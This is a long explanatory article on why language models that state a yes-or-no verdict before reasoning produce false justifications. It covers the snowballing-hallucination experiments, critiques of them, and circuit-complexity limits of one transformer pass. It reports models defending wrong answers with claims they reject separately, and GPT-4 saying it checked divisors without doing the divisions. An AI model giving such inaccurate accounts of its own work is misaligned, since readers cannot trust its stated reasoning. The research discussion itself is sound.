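# Premature commitment: when a language model states its answer before doing the computation the answer needs

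## How a language model comes to state an answer

Premature commitment is when a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question that takes several steps to work out by writing the answer first and the reasons afterwards. Researchers study this pattern because it may explain some hallucinations, the false statements that these models produce as fluently as true ones. If so, a model can make false statements even when it has all the relevant facts, because they follow from an answer it stated too early.

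In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, meaning a number divisible only by 1 and itself. GPT-4 answered that it is not, and gave as its reason that 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not, so ignorance about 13 cannot explain the false factorization. The researchers collected hundreds of such contradictions and proposed an explanation based on how a language model produces text.

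### Tokens and the loop that writes them

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one of these candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If it adds "all", the most probable next word is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker. Models that work this way are called autoregressive because everything they have generated so far becomes part of their next input.

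The units in this loop are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Yes" and "No" are normally one token each, and the token that states the model's answer is the verdict token. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into chunks from the left, so 9677 becomes 967 followed by 7. Both models became much better at arithmetic when the study used commas to make the chunks start from the right. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models use chunks of up to three, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Some arithmetic mistakes may therefore come from how a number is split into tokens rather than from when the model states its answer.

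### What happens in one forward pass

Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector separately. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one output token.

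A language model's designers fix the number of layers before training. Jurafsky and Martin, in their 2025 draft, give a range from 12 to 96 or more, with 96 in the largest version of GPT-3. A question about the number 7 goes through the same layers as a question about a twenty-digit number.

A longer prompt brings more computation, but it adds only width (more vectors side by side), not depth (the number of layers that each build on the one below). The network processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer. Older recurrent networks read a text one word after another, so the number of sequential steps they needed grew with its length. In a transformer, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, an attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential steps, which made transformers fast to train.

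He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that, within one pass, a vector can draw only on vectors from the layer below, so information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers. Padding the input with filler, such as a row of dots, does not raise this limit. Filler lets the network do more work in parallel, which helps with problems whose parts can be solved at the same time, but not with a long calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one.

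Writing a token adds depth to the computation. The new token enters at the bottom of the stack and the next pass starts from it, so a result that took one whole pass to compute can be used throughout another. Later passes can also read the internal vectors from earlier positions, but only at layers above the ones that produced them. Information inside the network therefore always moves upward, and only the written token carries a result from the top back to the bottom. A model that writes T tokens has put the question through T passes in sequence.

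*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) puts the whole loop into two lines:

f₀(x) = x

fₖ₊₁(x) = fₖ(x) · Dec(TF(fₖ(x)))

Here x is the prompt, TF is one forward pass, Dec is the rule that picks a token from the scores, and the dot stands for adding that token to the end of the text.

### Picking a token, and keeping it

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The common alternative, sampling, draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour the most probable tokens more strongly. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidate words, the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding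 in their main experiments, so the wrong verdicts they counted were the model's most probable first tokens rather than results of random sampling.

Under either rule, a token is final once the model has written it; *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) calls each one "an irrevocable commitment". A model can write a few sentences later that its first answer was wrong, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do so in a small number of cases. But the word "No" stays in the text and is part of the input to every later pass.

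### Training to answer and training to reason

A model's tendency to begin with its answer seems to come from the text it is trained on. Nothing in the loop that generates its output requires it. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, but this alone does not make it answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The model learns to respond to instructions, and it also learns the form that responses usually take.

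English speakers tend to answer a yes-or-no question by saying yes or no and then explaining, and Zhang and colleagues expected instruction-tuned models to do the same. On their test questions, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. In many of the remaining responses, the model indicated its answer within the first few words. A response that gives the verdict before the reasons is an answer-first output.

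The alternative is a reasoning-first output, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its verdict. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. At first they had to prompt for it, by including worked examples or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train for it directly by giving the model problems whose answers a program can check, for instance in mathematics, and using reinforcement learning to reward correct results. Jurafsky and Martin note that, as a result, modern models produce chains of thought by default. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and it typically writes its chain in a separate thinking block before the reply. In direct answering, the model writes no chain, and its verdict comes from a single pass over the prompt.

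The model generates a thinking block in the same loop, as ordinary tokens, but users do not always see it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their chains of thought. Google shows the full thinking in one of its consoles but withholds it from programs that call the model, and Anthropic has a mode that returns the raw text. A reply that opens with "No" may therefore follow thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning. Readers can tell whether the verdict came first only if they know the order in which the model generated the text, which can differ from the order on the page.

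### One question, two orders

The schoolbook way to check whether 9677 is prime is to try dividing it by every prime up to its square root, which is a little over 98. There are 25 such primes, from 2 to 97, and if none of them divides 9677, it is prime. Suppose a model with 96 layers answers the question twice, each time writing one verdict token and 300 tokens of reasoning, once with the verdict first and once with the reasoning first.

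| When the verdict token appears | Answer-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Text the network has to work from | The question | The question and 300 tokens of reasoning |
| Forward passes so far, including the one that yields the verdict | 1 | 301 |
| Longest possible sequence of layers, each building on the last | 96 | 28,896 (301 × 96) |
| Where the trial divisions can take place | Inside the one pass, largely side by side | In the written text, where later steps can use earlier results |
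| Task left for the final pass | Settle the whole question | Read the result off the finished reasoning |

The two responses are equally long and take about the same amount of computation in total, but in the answer-first response, 300 of the 301 passes come after the answer. Even if the model divides by 13 correctly in its explanation, the "No" at the top remains unchanged.

The figures for the reasoning-first response are upper limits, because a model can fill 300 tokens with remarks that bring it no closer to an answer, or make a mistake in the second line and build on it. He and colleagues stress that the verdict still comes from one pass, which is no deeper than any other, so if a problem needs many dependent steps, those steps have to happen in the chain. The answer-first column does not show that the verdict will be wrong. In a single pass, the model might recall from training that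 9677 is prime, or use a shortcut that is usually right.

### The hypothesis in four premises

Zhang and colleagues expected a model to give false explanations whenever a question leads it to answer before explaining and a transformer cannot find the answer in a single step. Their full hypothesis has four premises.

1. **The model states its verdict first.** The "Yes" or "No" comes before any written reasoning, so it is the product of one forward pass over the prompt.

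2. **The verdict needs more computation than one pass provides.** This is a claim about the problem as well as the network. The mathematical results behind it concern inputs that can grow without limit, and the researchers note that it holds only above a certain size of number or graph. Whether a four-digit number is large enough is a separate matter.

3. **The verdict is therefore often wrong.** Strictly, premise 2 implies only that the model must sometimes fail. How often it fails depends on how well it can guess, and on which questions the testers choose.

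4. **The model then fits its explanation to the verdict.** Since the verdict stays in the text and the model has learned to write coherent continuations, it produces reasons that agree with "No", including a factorization that it rejects when the question comes up separately. This premise could hold even if premise 2 were false, because a model might defend a wrong verdict in the same way whatever had caused the mistake.

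## The snowballing hypothesis and the experiment behind it

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper in May 2023 and published a longer version in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They named the two properties that make a question risky: "initial committal" (the model states its verdict first) and "inherently sequential" (one forward pass is not enough to find the answer). An explanation that supports a wrong verdict must contain a mistake.

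Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models rarely take back a wrong answer partway through explaining it. The first is that a model in training only continues text from its training data, so it gets no practice in continuing text that contains its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. The second is that finished writing seldom includes the author's discarded drafts, so a model sees few examples of a writer withdrawing a wrong answer. The experiment did not test either suggestion.

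### Three sets of 500 questions

The researchers built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, and every question within a set has the same correct answer. They chose this design so that a wrong answer would need a specific claim to support it, such as a factorization, which they could check.

**Primes.** Each question asks whether a number is prime. The researchers drew the numbers at random from the primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always "Yes". In one example, GPT-4 answered that 10733 is not prime and gave the factorization 3 × 3577, but that product is 10731.

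**Senators.** Each question asks whether any senator from a given US state ever attended a given college. The researchers chose twelve well-known colleges, leaving out the ones members of Congress most often attended, and paired them with the states. They then removed by hand every pair for which such a senator existed, so the correct answer is always "No".

**Flights.** Each question lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, named by letters, and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another. Only the letters change between questions. The map always has two separate networks of seven cities. In each network, a starting city has flights to two others, and each of those has flights to two more. The question always asks for a route from the starting city of one network to an end point of the other, so the correct answer is always "No". Flights leave the first city and arrive at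 the second, so a model cannot get the answer just by noticing that one of them has no flights.

Zhang and colleagues cite mathematical results for their "inherently sequential" condition on primality and graph connectivity, the general form of the flight problem. They expected the senator questions, which depend on recalling facts about one state's senators, to be too hard for one pass as well, but they gave no proof.

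### Asking about the claim in a new session

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and the 2024 version of the paper added LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. They asked each question without giving examples or asking the model to reason first. Every wrong answer came with a justification. The researchers extracted the claim from it and asked the same model about that claim in a new session, where the model could not see its earlier answer. They counted the claim as a snowballed hallucination if the model now rejected it.

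In the follow-up questions about primes, the researchers asked about one proposed factor at a time. GPT-4 had answered that 9791 equals 13 × 751, but in new sessions it answered that 9791 is divisible by neither 13 nor 751. For flights, the researchers repeated the whole list and asked whether a particular flight was on it. In one case, GPT-4 had described a route of five flights from city F to city I. Four of them were real, but GPT-4 had made up the fifth, from K to G, which was the link needed to join the two separate networks. In a new session, it correctly answered that there was no such flight.

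For senators, the model had to confirm both the state and the college. Sometimes it repeated its false claim, as when GPT-4 stated twice that Willis Smith of North Carolina went to Dartmouth. The researchers did not count such cases, since the model may have the fact wrong.

One of their examples is not a clear contradiction. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale of New Hampshire as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, adding that he graduated from Bowdoin College and later went to Pennsylvania's law school. When the researchers asked whether Pennsylvania was Hale's alma mater, GPT-4 answered that it was Bowdoin. The researchers counted this as a contradiction, although GPT-4 had also named Bowdoin in its first answer and they had not asked it about the law school.

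### What the models got wrong

The researchers repeated the tests on newer versions of the two OpenAI models in March 2024. The table shows the share of questions each model answered wrongly.

| Model | First token "Yes" or "No" | Flights | Primes | Senators | Mean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 98.40% | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95.67% | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
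| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | No figure given | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | No figure given | 97.0% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | No figure given | 76.2% | 98.8% | 52.6% | 75.9% |

The next table shows how many of the false claims each model rejected in a new session, as the researchers printed the figures.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
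| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 396 of 410 (96.6%) | 125 of 339 (36.9%) | 98 of 153 (68.6%) | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 417 of 442 (94.3%) | 346 of 374 (92.5%) | 323 of 435 (74.3%) | 87.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 474 of 487 (97.3%) | 215 of 248 (86.7%) | 257 of 265 (97.0%) | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 464 of 485 (95.7%) | 470 of 473 (99.4%) | 363 of 471 (77.1%) | 90.7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 356 of 381 (93.4%) | 478 of 494 (96.8%) | 237 of 263 (90.1%) | 93.4% |

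Two of the senator entries contain errors, though neither changes the overall result. The 2023 entry for GPT-3.5 gives 98 of 153 as 68.6%, but 98 of 153 is 64.1%, and 68.6% would be 105. The 2024 entry for GPT-3.5 gives a total of 471, but the model's error count is 371. If 371 is right, the model rejected 97.8% of its false claims, not 77.1%.

Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives only the means for the original tests (67%, 87% and 94%), but one result was much lower. In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factorizations. It did not contradict itself in the other cases, and the simplest explanation is that it was bad at division. GPT-4, generally considered the better model, had a higher error rate than GPT-3.5 in all three sets that year.

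### Attempts to stop the snowballing

Zhang and colleagues first tried changing how the program picks tokens. If a model gave "Yes" and "No" nearly equal probabilities, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 or 0.9 would often change its answer, but error rates barely moved. GPT-4's mean error rate was 83.4% at temperature 0, 82.5% at 0.6 and 81.7% at 0.9, and the share of its false claims that it identified as false stayed around 85%.

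The researchers also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate responses and picks the one with the highest overall probability. In principle, this could lead the model to drop a wrong verdict, because a response that begins with one may have to continue with an improbable explanation. OpenAI did not offer beam search, so the researchers tested it only on LLaMA, with ten candidates. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the mean did not change. The paper's tables give different error counts for the flight questions, 459 in one and 495 in another.

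Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked far better on the OpenAI models. On the three original sets, GPT-3.5's mean error rate fell to 9.4% and GPT-4's to 3.9%, and both models answered every senator question correctly. LLaMA's mean error rate stayed at 66.9%, and its error rate on primes rose to 73.4%.

Most of the remaining mistakes snowballed. GPT-4 made only 58 errors on 1,500 questions, but 55 of those errors relied on a claim that it rejected in a new session. These mistakes began inside the reasoning. In one response, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then considered the flight that did not exist. A model can therefore build on an earlier mistake even before it states a verdict. The number of snowballed hallucinations still fell sharply, from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4.

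The researchers then made the questions harder by combining three problems into one. A model had to say whether any of three numbers was not prime, which of three states had ever had a senator from a certain college, or which of three pairs of cities had a connecting route. The correct answer was again meant to be "none" every time, although the sample question in the paper includes 2171, which is not prime (13 × 167).

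| Questions and prompt | GPT-3.5 mean error rate | GPT-4 mean error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions, no added instruction | 60.1% | 83.4% |
| Single questions, "Let's think step by step" | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Three-part questions, "Let's think step by step" | 60.2% | 56.9% |

The extra chances for error in a three-part question explain only a small part of the increase. GPT-4 got 7.4% of single primes wrong with the step-by-step prompt. At that rate per number, it would have failed on about 21% of the groups of three, but it failed on 70.4%. On the senator questions, its error rate rose from zero to 60.2%. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had gone back to stating answers before working them out, despite the instruction to think step by step.

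They suggested training models to reason before answering, and training them on examples that include a mistake and its correction so that the models learn to withdraw wrong answers. They did not test either idea.

### What a habit of saying "No" would produce

Every number in the prime set is prime, so the error rate on that set is how often the model answered "No". A model that always answered "No" would be wrong 100% of the time without doing any calculation, and one that chose between "Yes" and "No" at random would be wrong about half the time, as LLaMA was.

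A model that always answered "No" would pass the follow-up test. A prime is not divisible by any smaller number except 1, so "No" is the correct answer to "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" and to the same question about any other false factor. The model would appear to make 500 mistakes and then recognise all of them. GPT-4 came close to this in March 2024, when it answered "No" to 494 of the 500 primes and rejected 478 of the 494 factorizations.

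A model that cannot divide might also learn that "No" is usually a safe guess, since only one whole number in 13 is divisible by 13. The experiment included no cases where the proposed factor divides the number, so it could not show whether the models could judge divisibility at all.

A dispute over a different paper revealed this problem. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same 500 primes. As Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of them in March and only 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the test contained only primes. They gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would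 not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed which answer they guessed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers chosen at random from the same range, without excluding the easy ones. Their prompt asked the models to think step by step and then answer. The table shows how often each version answered that a number was composite.

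| Model version | Primes called composite | Composites called composite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The March version of GPT-3.5 answered "composite" slightly more often for primes than for composites, so its answer contained no useful information about the number. This was probably the version that Zhang and colleagues tested in April and May. Someone who saw only its 85% error rate on primes might have concluded that primes were especially hard for it.

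Chen and colleagues also asked for a plain "Yes" or "No" without any reasoning, which is closer to the original experiment. Accuracy on the 1,000 numbers was between 50.5% and 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%. About two thirds of the composite numbers in this range are even or end in 5, so calling those composite and all other numbers prime would be right about 84% of the time. A network does not need many layers to check the last digit, so too little computation cannot be the only reason for these errors, whether or not a full primality test fits into one pass.

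The objection also weakens the evidence that step-by-step reasoning fixed the problem. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got all but two of the 500 primes right in the snowballing experiment, but a model that had switched to always saying "Yes" would have got all of them right. Narayanan and Kapoor read GPT-4's step-by-step responses and found that it often listed the primes it needed to check, then declared that none of them divided the number without doing the divisions. Responding this way gives the right answer for every prime but the wrong answer for most composites without an obvious small factor.

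The two studies also show how much the prompt's exact wording matters. With "Let's think step by step", GPT-3.5 got 0.4% of the primes wrong. With Chen and colleagues' prompt, which ended by asking for "[Yes]" or "[No]", it got 85.2% of the same primes wrong. Chen and colleagues explain that the March version tended to write "[No]" first and reason afterwards. Asked about 17077, it began with "[No]", went through possible divisors, found none and concluded that 17077 is prime. The order of answer and reasoning evidently mattered here, but the reasoning contradicted the answer instead of defending it, which is the opposite of snowballing. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

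A habit of saying "No" does not fit all the results on primes either. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023, it accepted most of its own false factors in the follow-up questions, answering "Yes" where the habit would have produced "No".

### Why the flight questions are better evidence

On the flight questions, the wrong answer is "Yes" and the correct answer to the follow-up is "No". In 2023, GPT-4 answered "Yes" to 442 of the 500 questions, then rejected its own route in 417 of those cases. A fixed preference for one word cannot explain both the flight results and the prime results. On the flight questions, a model that always preferred "No" would have got the original questions right, while one that always preferred "Yes" would have confirmed the invented flights.

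Missing knowledge cannot explain the false claims about flights either, because the model had the complete list of flights in both sessions. The flight questions are therefore the study's strongest evidence that models write claims they can recognise as false.

They are weaker evidence about why the verdict was wrong. No pair of cities in the set has a route between them, so nobody knows whether GPT-4 would have said "Yes" more often when a route existed. A different bias could also explain the errors in all three sets. The correct answer is always that something does not exist, whether a divisor of the number, a senator who fits the description, or a route between the cities. A model inclined to say that the thing exists and give an example would answer "No" to the prime questions and "Yes" to the other two, and it would be wrong every time. The three-part questions have the same weakness.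 Ruling this out would require matching questions about real senators and real routes, like those Chen and colleagues provided for composite numbers.

The follow-up questions are also easier than the originals. Looking up one flight in a list takes less work than searching for a route, so a model that rejects the flight from K to G could still be unable to solve the original problem. The contradiction shows that the model could have recognised the false step, but not that the word "Yes" caused the model to invent it, since whatever led to the wrong verdict might also have led to the false route.

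### Tests on later models

There appears to be no published rerun of the full experiment, including the follow-up questions in a new session, on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models often reason before they reply, so researchers would have to turn that reasoning off to recreate the original conditions. Leaving it on would test something different.

The closest thing to a replication is *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes all three sets of questions. The researchers tested 14 models, the newest from 2024, and told each one to begin with yes or no and then give its supporting evidence. Their hallucination score is the average share of false claims in a response, counting the yes or no as a claim. GPT-4 scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B 0.87, so very high error rates are not specific to the models in the original study. But the researchers did not ask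 the models about their claims separately, so the results cannot show how many of the false claims were snowballed.

Their scores are another reason to doubt that these questions measure ability. The best (lowest) score, 0.39, came from RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest and weakest models in the comparison, and Alpaca 7B, at 0.55, also did better than GPT-4. Llama-2 7B and 13B scored 0.57 and 0.58, while Llama-2 70B scored 0.84. When the correct answer is always the same, a model that guesses at random can easily beat a more capable model that consistently prefers the wrong answer.

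Ravichander and colleagues found some evidence that missing knowledge is not the main problem. When Llama models named the wrong college for a senator, the correct one was usually in a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' training data. But a model can't always recall a fact that appears in its training data, so this is weaker evidence than the answer to a follow-up question would have been.

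Other projects have reused the questions for different purposes. garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, includes the flight questions. Its main check is whether the reply starts with "Yes", which detects the wrong verdict but not the false explanation. *SCE* (2025) tests a hallucination detection method on the prime and senator questions, using wrong answers that its authors wrote themselves.

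Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how errors build up in long factual answers from newer models in the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families. In Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Part of this could be because some stretches of an answer deal with more obscure facts than others. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened while the models were writing, using a stronger model to find risky points and make certain tokens less likely. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result fits the idea that early mistakes lead to later ones, but the stronger model's own knowledge may also have helped. The study did not use yes-or-no questions or ask the models to check their claims separately.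 *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) has a similar name but is about how errors pass from one AI agent to the next in a chain.

In models that reason first, the false claim can come before the wrong verdict. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested reasoning models on colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. All the models whose reasoning the researchers could read sometimes invented connections between points. In some cases, a model wrongly answered that no colouring was possible, which would have been correct if the invented connections had been real. The researchers treat this as evidence, though not proof, that the invented connections caused the wrong answers.

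## What one forward pass cannot compute

The second premise of the snowballing hypothesis is that one forward pass does not provide enough computation to reach some verdicts. The arguments for it come from circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits needed to solve them.

### Circuits that can count

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates, each of which computes one new bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Depth measures time, because gates that don't depend on each other can work simultaneously.

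A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. A family has constant depth if the depth is the same for every n, and polynomial size if the number of gates never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n³.

The class AC0 consists of the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits can add two long numbers, but researchers proved in the 1980s that they cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd).

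The class TC0 has one more type of gate, the majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. This makes it possible to count. To check whether at least four out of five bits are 1, a circuit can feed a majority gate the five bits and two constant 0s, since four is more than half of seven. It can check every possible threshold this way at the same time. The count is exactly three if it is at least three but not at least four, and the parity is odd if the count is exactly one, three or any other odd number. This takes only a few levels of gates, however long the input is. TC0 circuits can also multiply, divide and sort.

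### Why a forward pass fits into TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can compute anything that a transformer computes in one forward pass. Their theorem assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with a precision proportional to log n, where n is the length of the prompt. The precision assumption is reasonable for real models, which typically use 16 or 32 bits, because log₂ n is about 20 for a prompt of a million tokens.

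The proof replaces each part of the network with a shallow circuit. Most steps combine a few stored numbers at a time. If those numbers have c × log₂ n bits between them, where n is the length of the prompt, they can take only nᶜ different values, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a lookup table with the result for every case. Reading from the table takes constant depth. Attention is harder because it adds up contributions from all n positions, but majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth too. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and 96 layers become a circuit about 96 times as deep, whatever the length of the prompt.

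Which problems are too hard for one forward pass depends partly on the numerical precision a theorist assumes. If the number of bits per value stays fixed as the prompt grows, attention cannot average over all positions accurately enough to count. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that one pass then falls within AC0, a class that excludes even simple problems such as parity.

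### The classes above TC0

The classes NC1, L and P all contain TC0. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of levels. L covers the problems an ordinary computer can solve with limited memory, and P covers those it can solve in limited time.

| Class | What it allows | Examples of problems it contains |
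|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | Constant depth, with majority gates as well | Counting, parity, multiplication, division, sorting |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, with two-input gates | Evaluating a logical formula, multiplying a sequence of permutations |
| L | Working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few counters | Checking whether two points in a two-way network are connected |
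| P | Running time up to a fixed power of n | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains all the problems in the classes above it in the table. The parity result proves that TC0 is larger than AC0. Each later class is only conjectured to be larger than the one before it, and nobody has even ruled out that TC0 and P are the same.

Mathematicians can prove little about the limits of circuits that count. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) shows that one very hard problem requires almost n^2.5 gates in a circuit with only two levels of threshold gates, which generalise majority gates. The previous best lower bound, almost n², was about a decade old. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a proof that no fixed power of n is enough, at any constant depth.

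### A serial problem worked by hand

Five objects, A to E, sit in a row, and a list of moves rearranges them. Each move cycles three objects among their positions. For example, "1 → 2 → 3 → 1" sends the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1.

| Step | Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | C A B D E |
| 2 | 3 → 4 → 5 → 3 | C A E B D |
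| 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | E C A B D |
| 4 | 2 → 4 → 5 → 2 | E D A C B |

A rearrangement like this is a permutation, and applying several in turn means multiplying them. The right-hand column is a chain of thought for the problem. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new move, so a single forward pass can easily write it. The last entry contains the answer.

The order of the moves matters. Swapping the first two gives E A B C D after step 2 instead of C A E B D, so counting how often each move occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement. Counting would be enough if the moves turned a dial with 60 positions, because turns add up to the same total in any order. A TC0 circuit can solve the dial problem for a list of any length.

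A circuit can multiply a list of permutations in pairs instead of going from left to right. It combines the first and second while it combines the third and fourth, and then combines the two results. This takes 7 rounds for 128 permutations, while the left-to-right method takes 127 multiplications in a row. The number of rounds grows as log n, which puts the problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is one of the hardest problems in NC1, because every other problem in the class can be rewritten as multiplying a list of permutations of five objects. If TC0 circuits could multiply such lists, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Assuming they are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply lists of every length in one pass.

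The theorem guarantees that a fixed network eventually fails, but the point of failure could be far beyond any prompt that people would actually write. For example, if a network needed four layers for each round of combining, a model with 96 layers would have room for 24 rounds, enough for nearly 17 million moves.

### What written tokens add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes before answering. With about log n steps, the model gains little and can still solve only problems in L. With a number of steps proportional to n, a suitable transformer can solve the permutation problem and many others that involve updating a state one symbol at a time. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The stronger results assume small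 changes to how the network normalises its vectors.

Li and colleagues similarly found that a transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. It does this by writing the value of one gate per token, starting from the inputs. By the time the model reaches a gate, the values it depends on are already in the text, so one pass can look them up and apply the gate. This breaks even a deep circuit into easy steps, written out as a long text.

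These theorems show only that a transformer with the right weights exists, not that training would find those weights or that a chatbot's chain of thought has this efficient structure.

Filler tokens, such as dots, cannot carry results forward in this way, so the calculation stays within TC0. They can still help with problems inside that class. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to detect whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, a task with many triples that can be checked independently. With dots, the models learned to solve problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. They learned this only from training examples that showed how to split the work into parallel parts, so a chatbot would not necessarily benefit from dots in its prompt.

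He and colleagues extend the argument to models that reason without writing text. Some systems feed a vector back into the network in place of a token, or repeat a block of layers several times. Diffusion language models draft the whole output at once and revise it over several rounds. In each case, a fixed number of repetitions keeps the computation shallow, so these models can replace a chain of thought only if the number of repetitions grows with the input. A vector carries far more information than a token, so fewer steps might be enough, but the number would still have to grow.

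### The ceiling of a task

A theorem that a network must fail on some inputs leaves open how often it fails. He and colleagues address this with the ceiling of a task, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

shallowₙ(d, s) = sup Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)]

Here C ranges over all circuits with TC0 gates, depth at most d and size at most nˢ. The input x comes from a specified distribution, y(x) is the correct answer, and r is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. "Sup" means the highest value that these circuits can reach or approach. The definition has to fix d and s first because, for any single input length, a large enough circuit could store every answer.

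The same limit applies to procedures that run a model several times, as long as the number of runs does not grow with the input. Five shallow circuits stacked together form a deeper circuit that still counts as shallow. So asking a model to answer, check and answer again does not get around the limit if each stage is a single pass.

He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if every family of shallow circuits gets at least one input wrong. Li and colleagues use the term in this sense.
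- A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed margin for all sufficiently long inputs.
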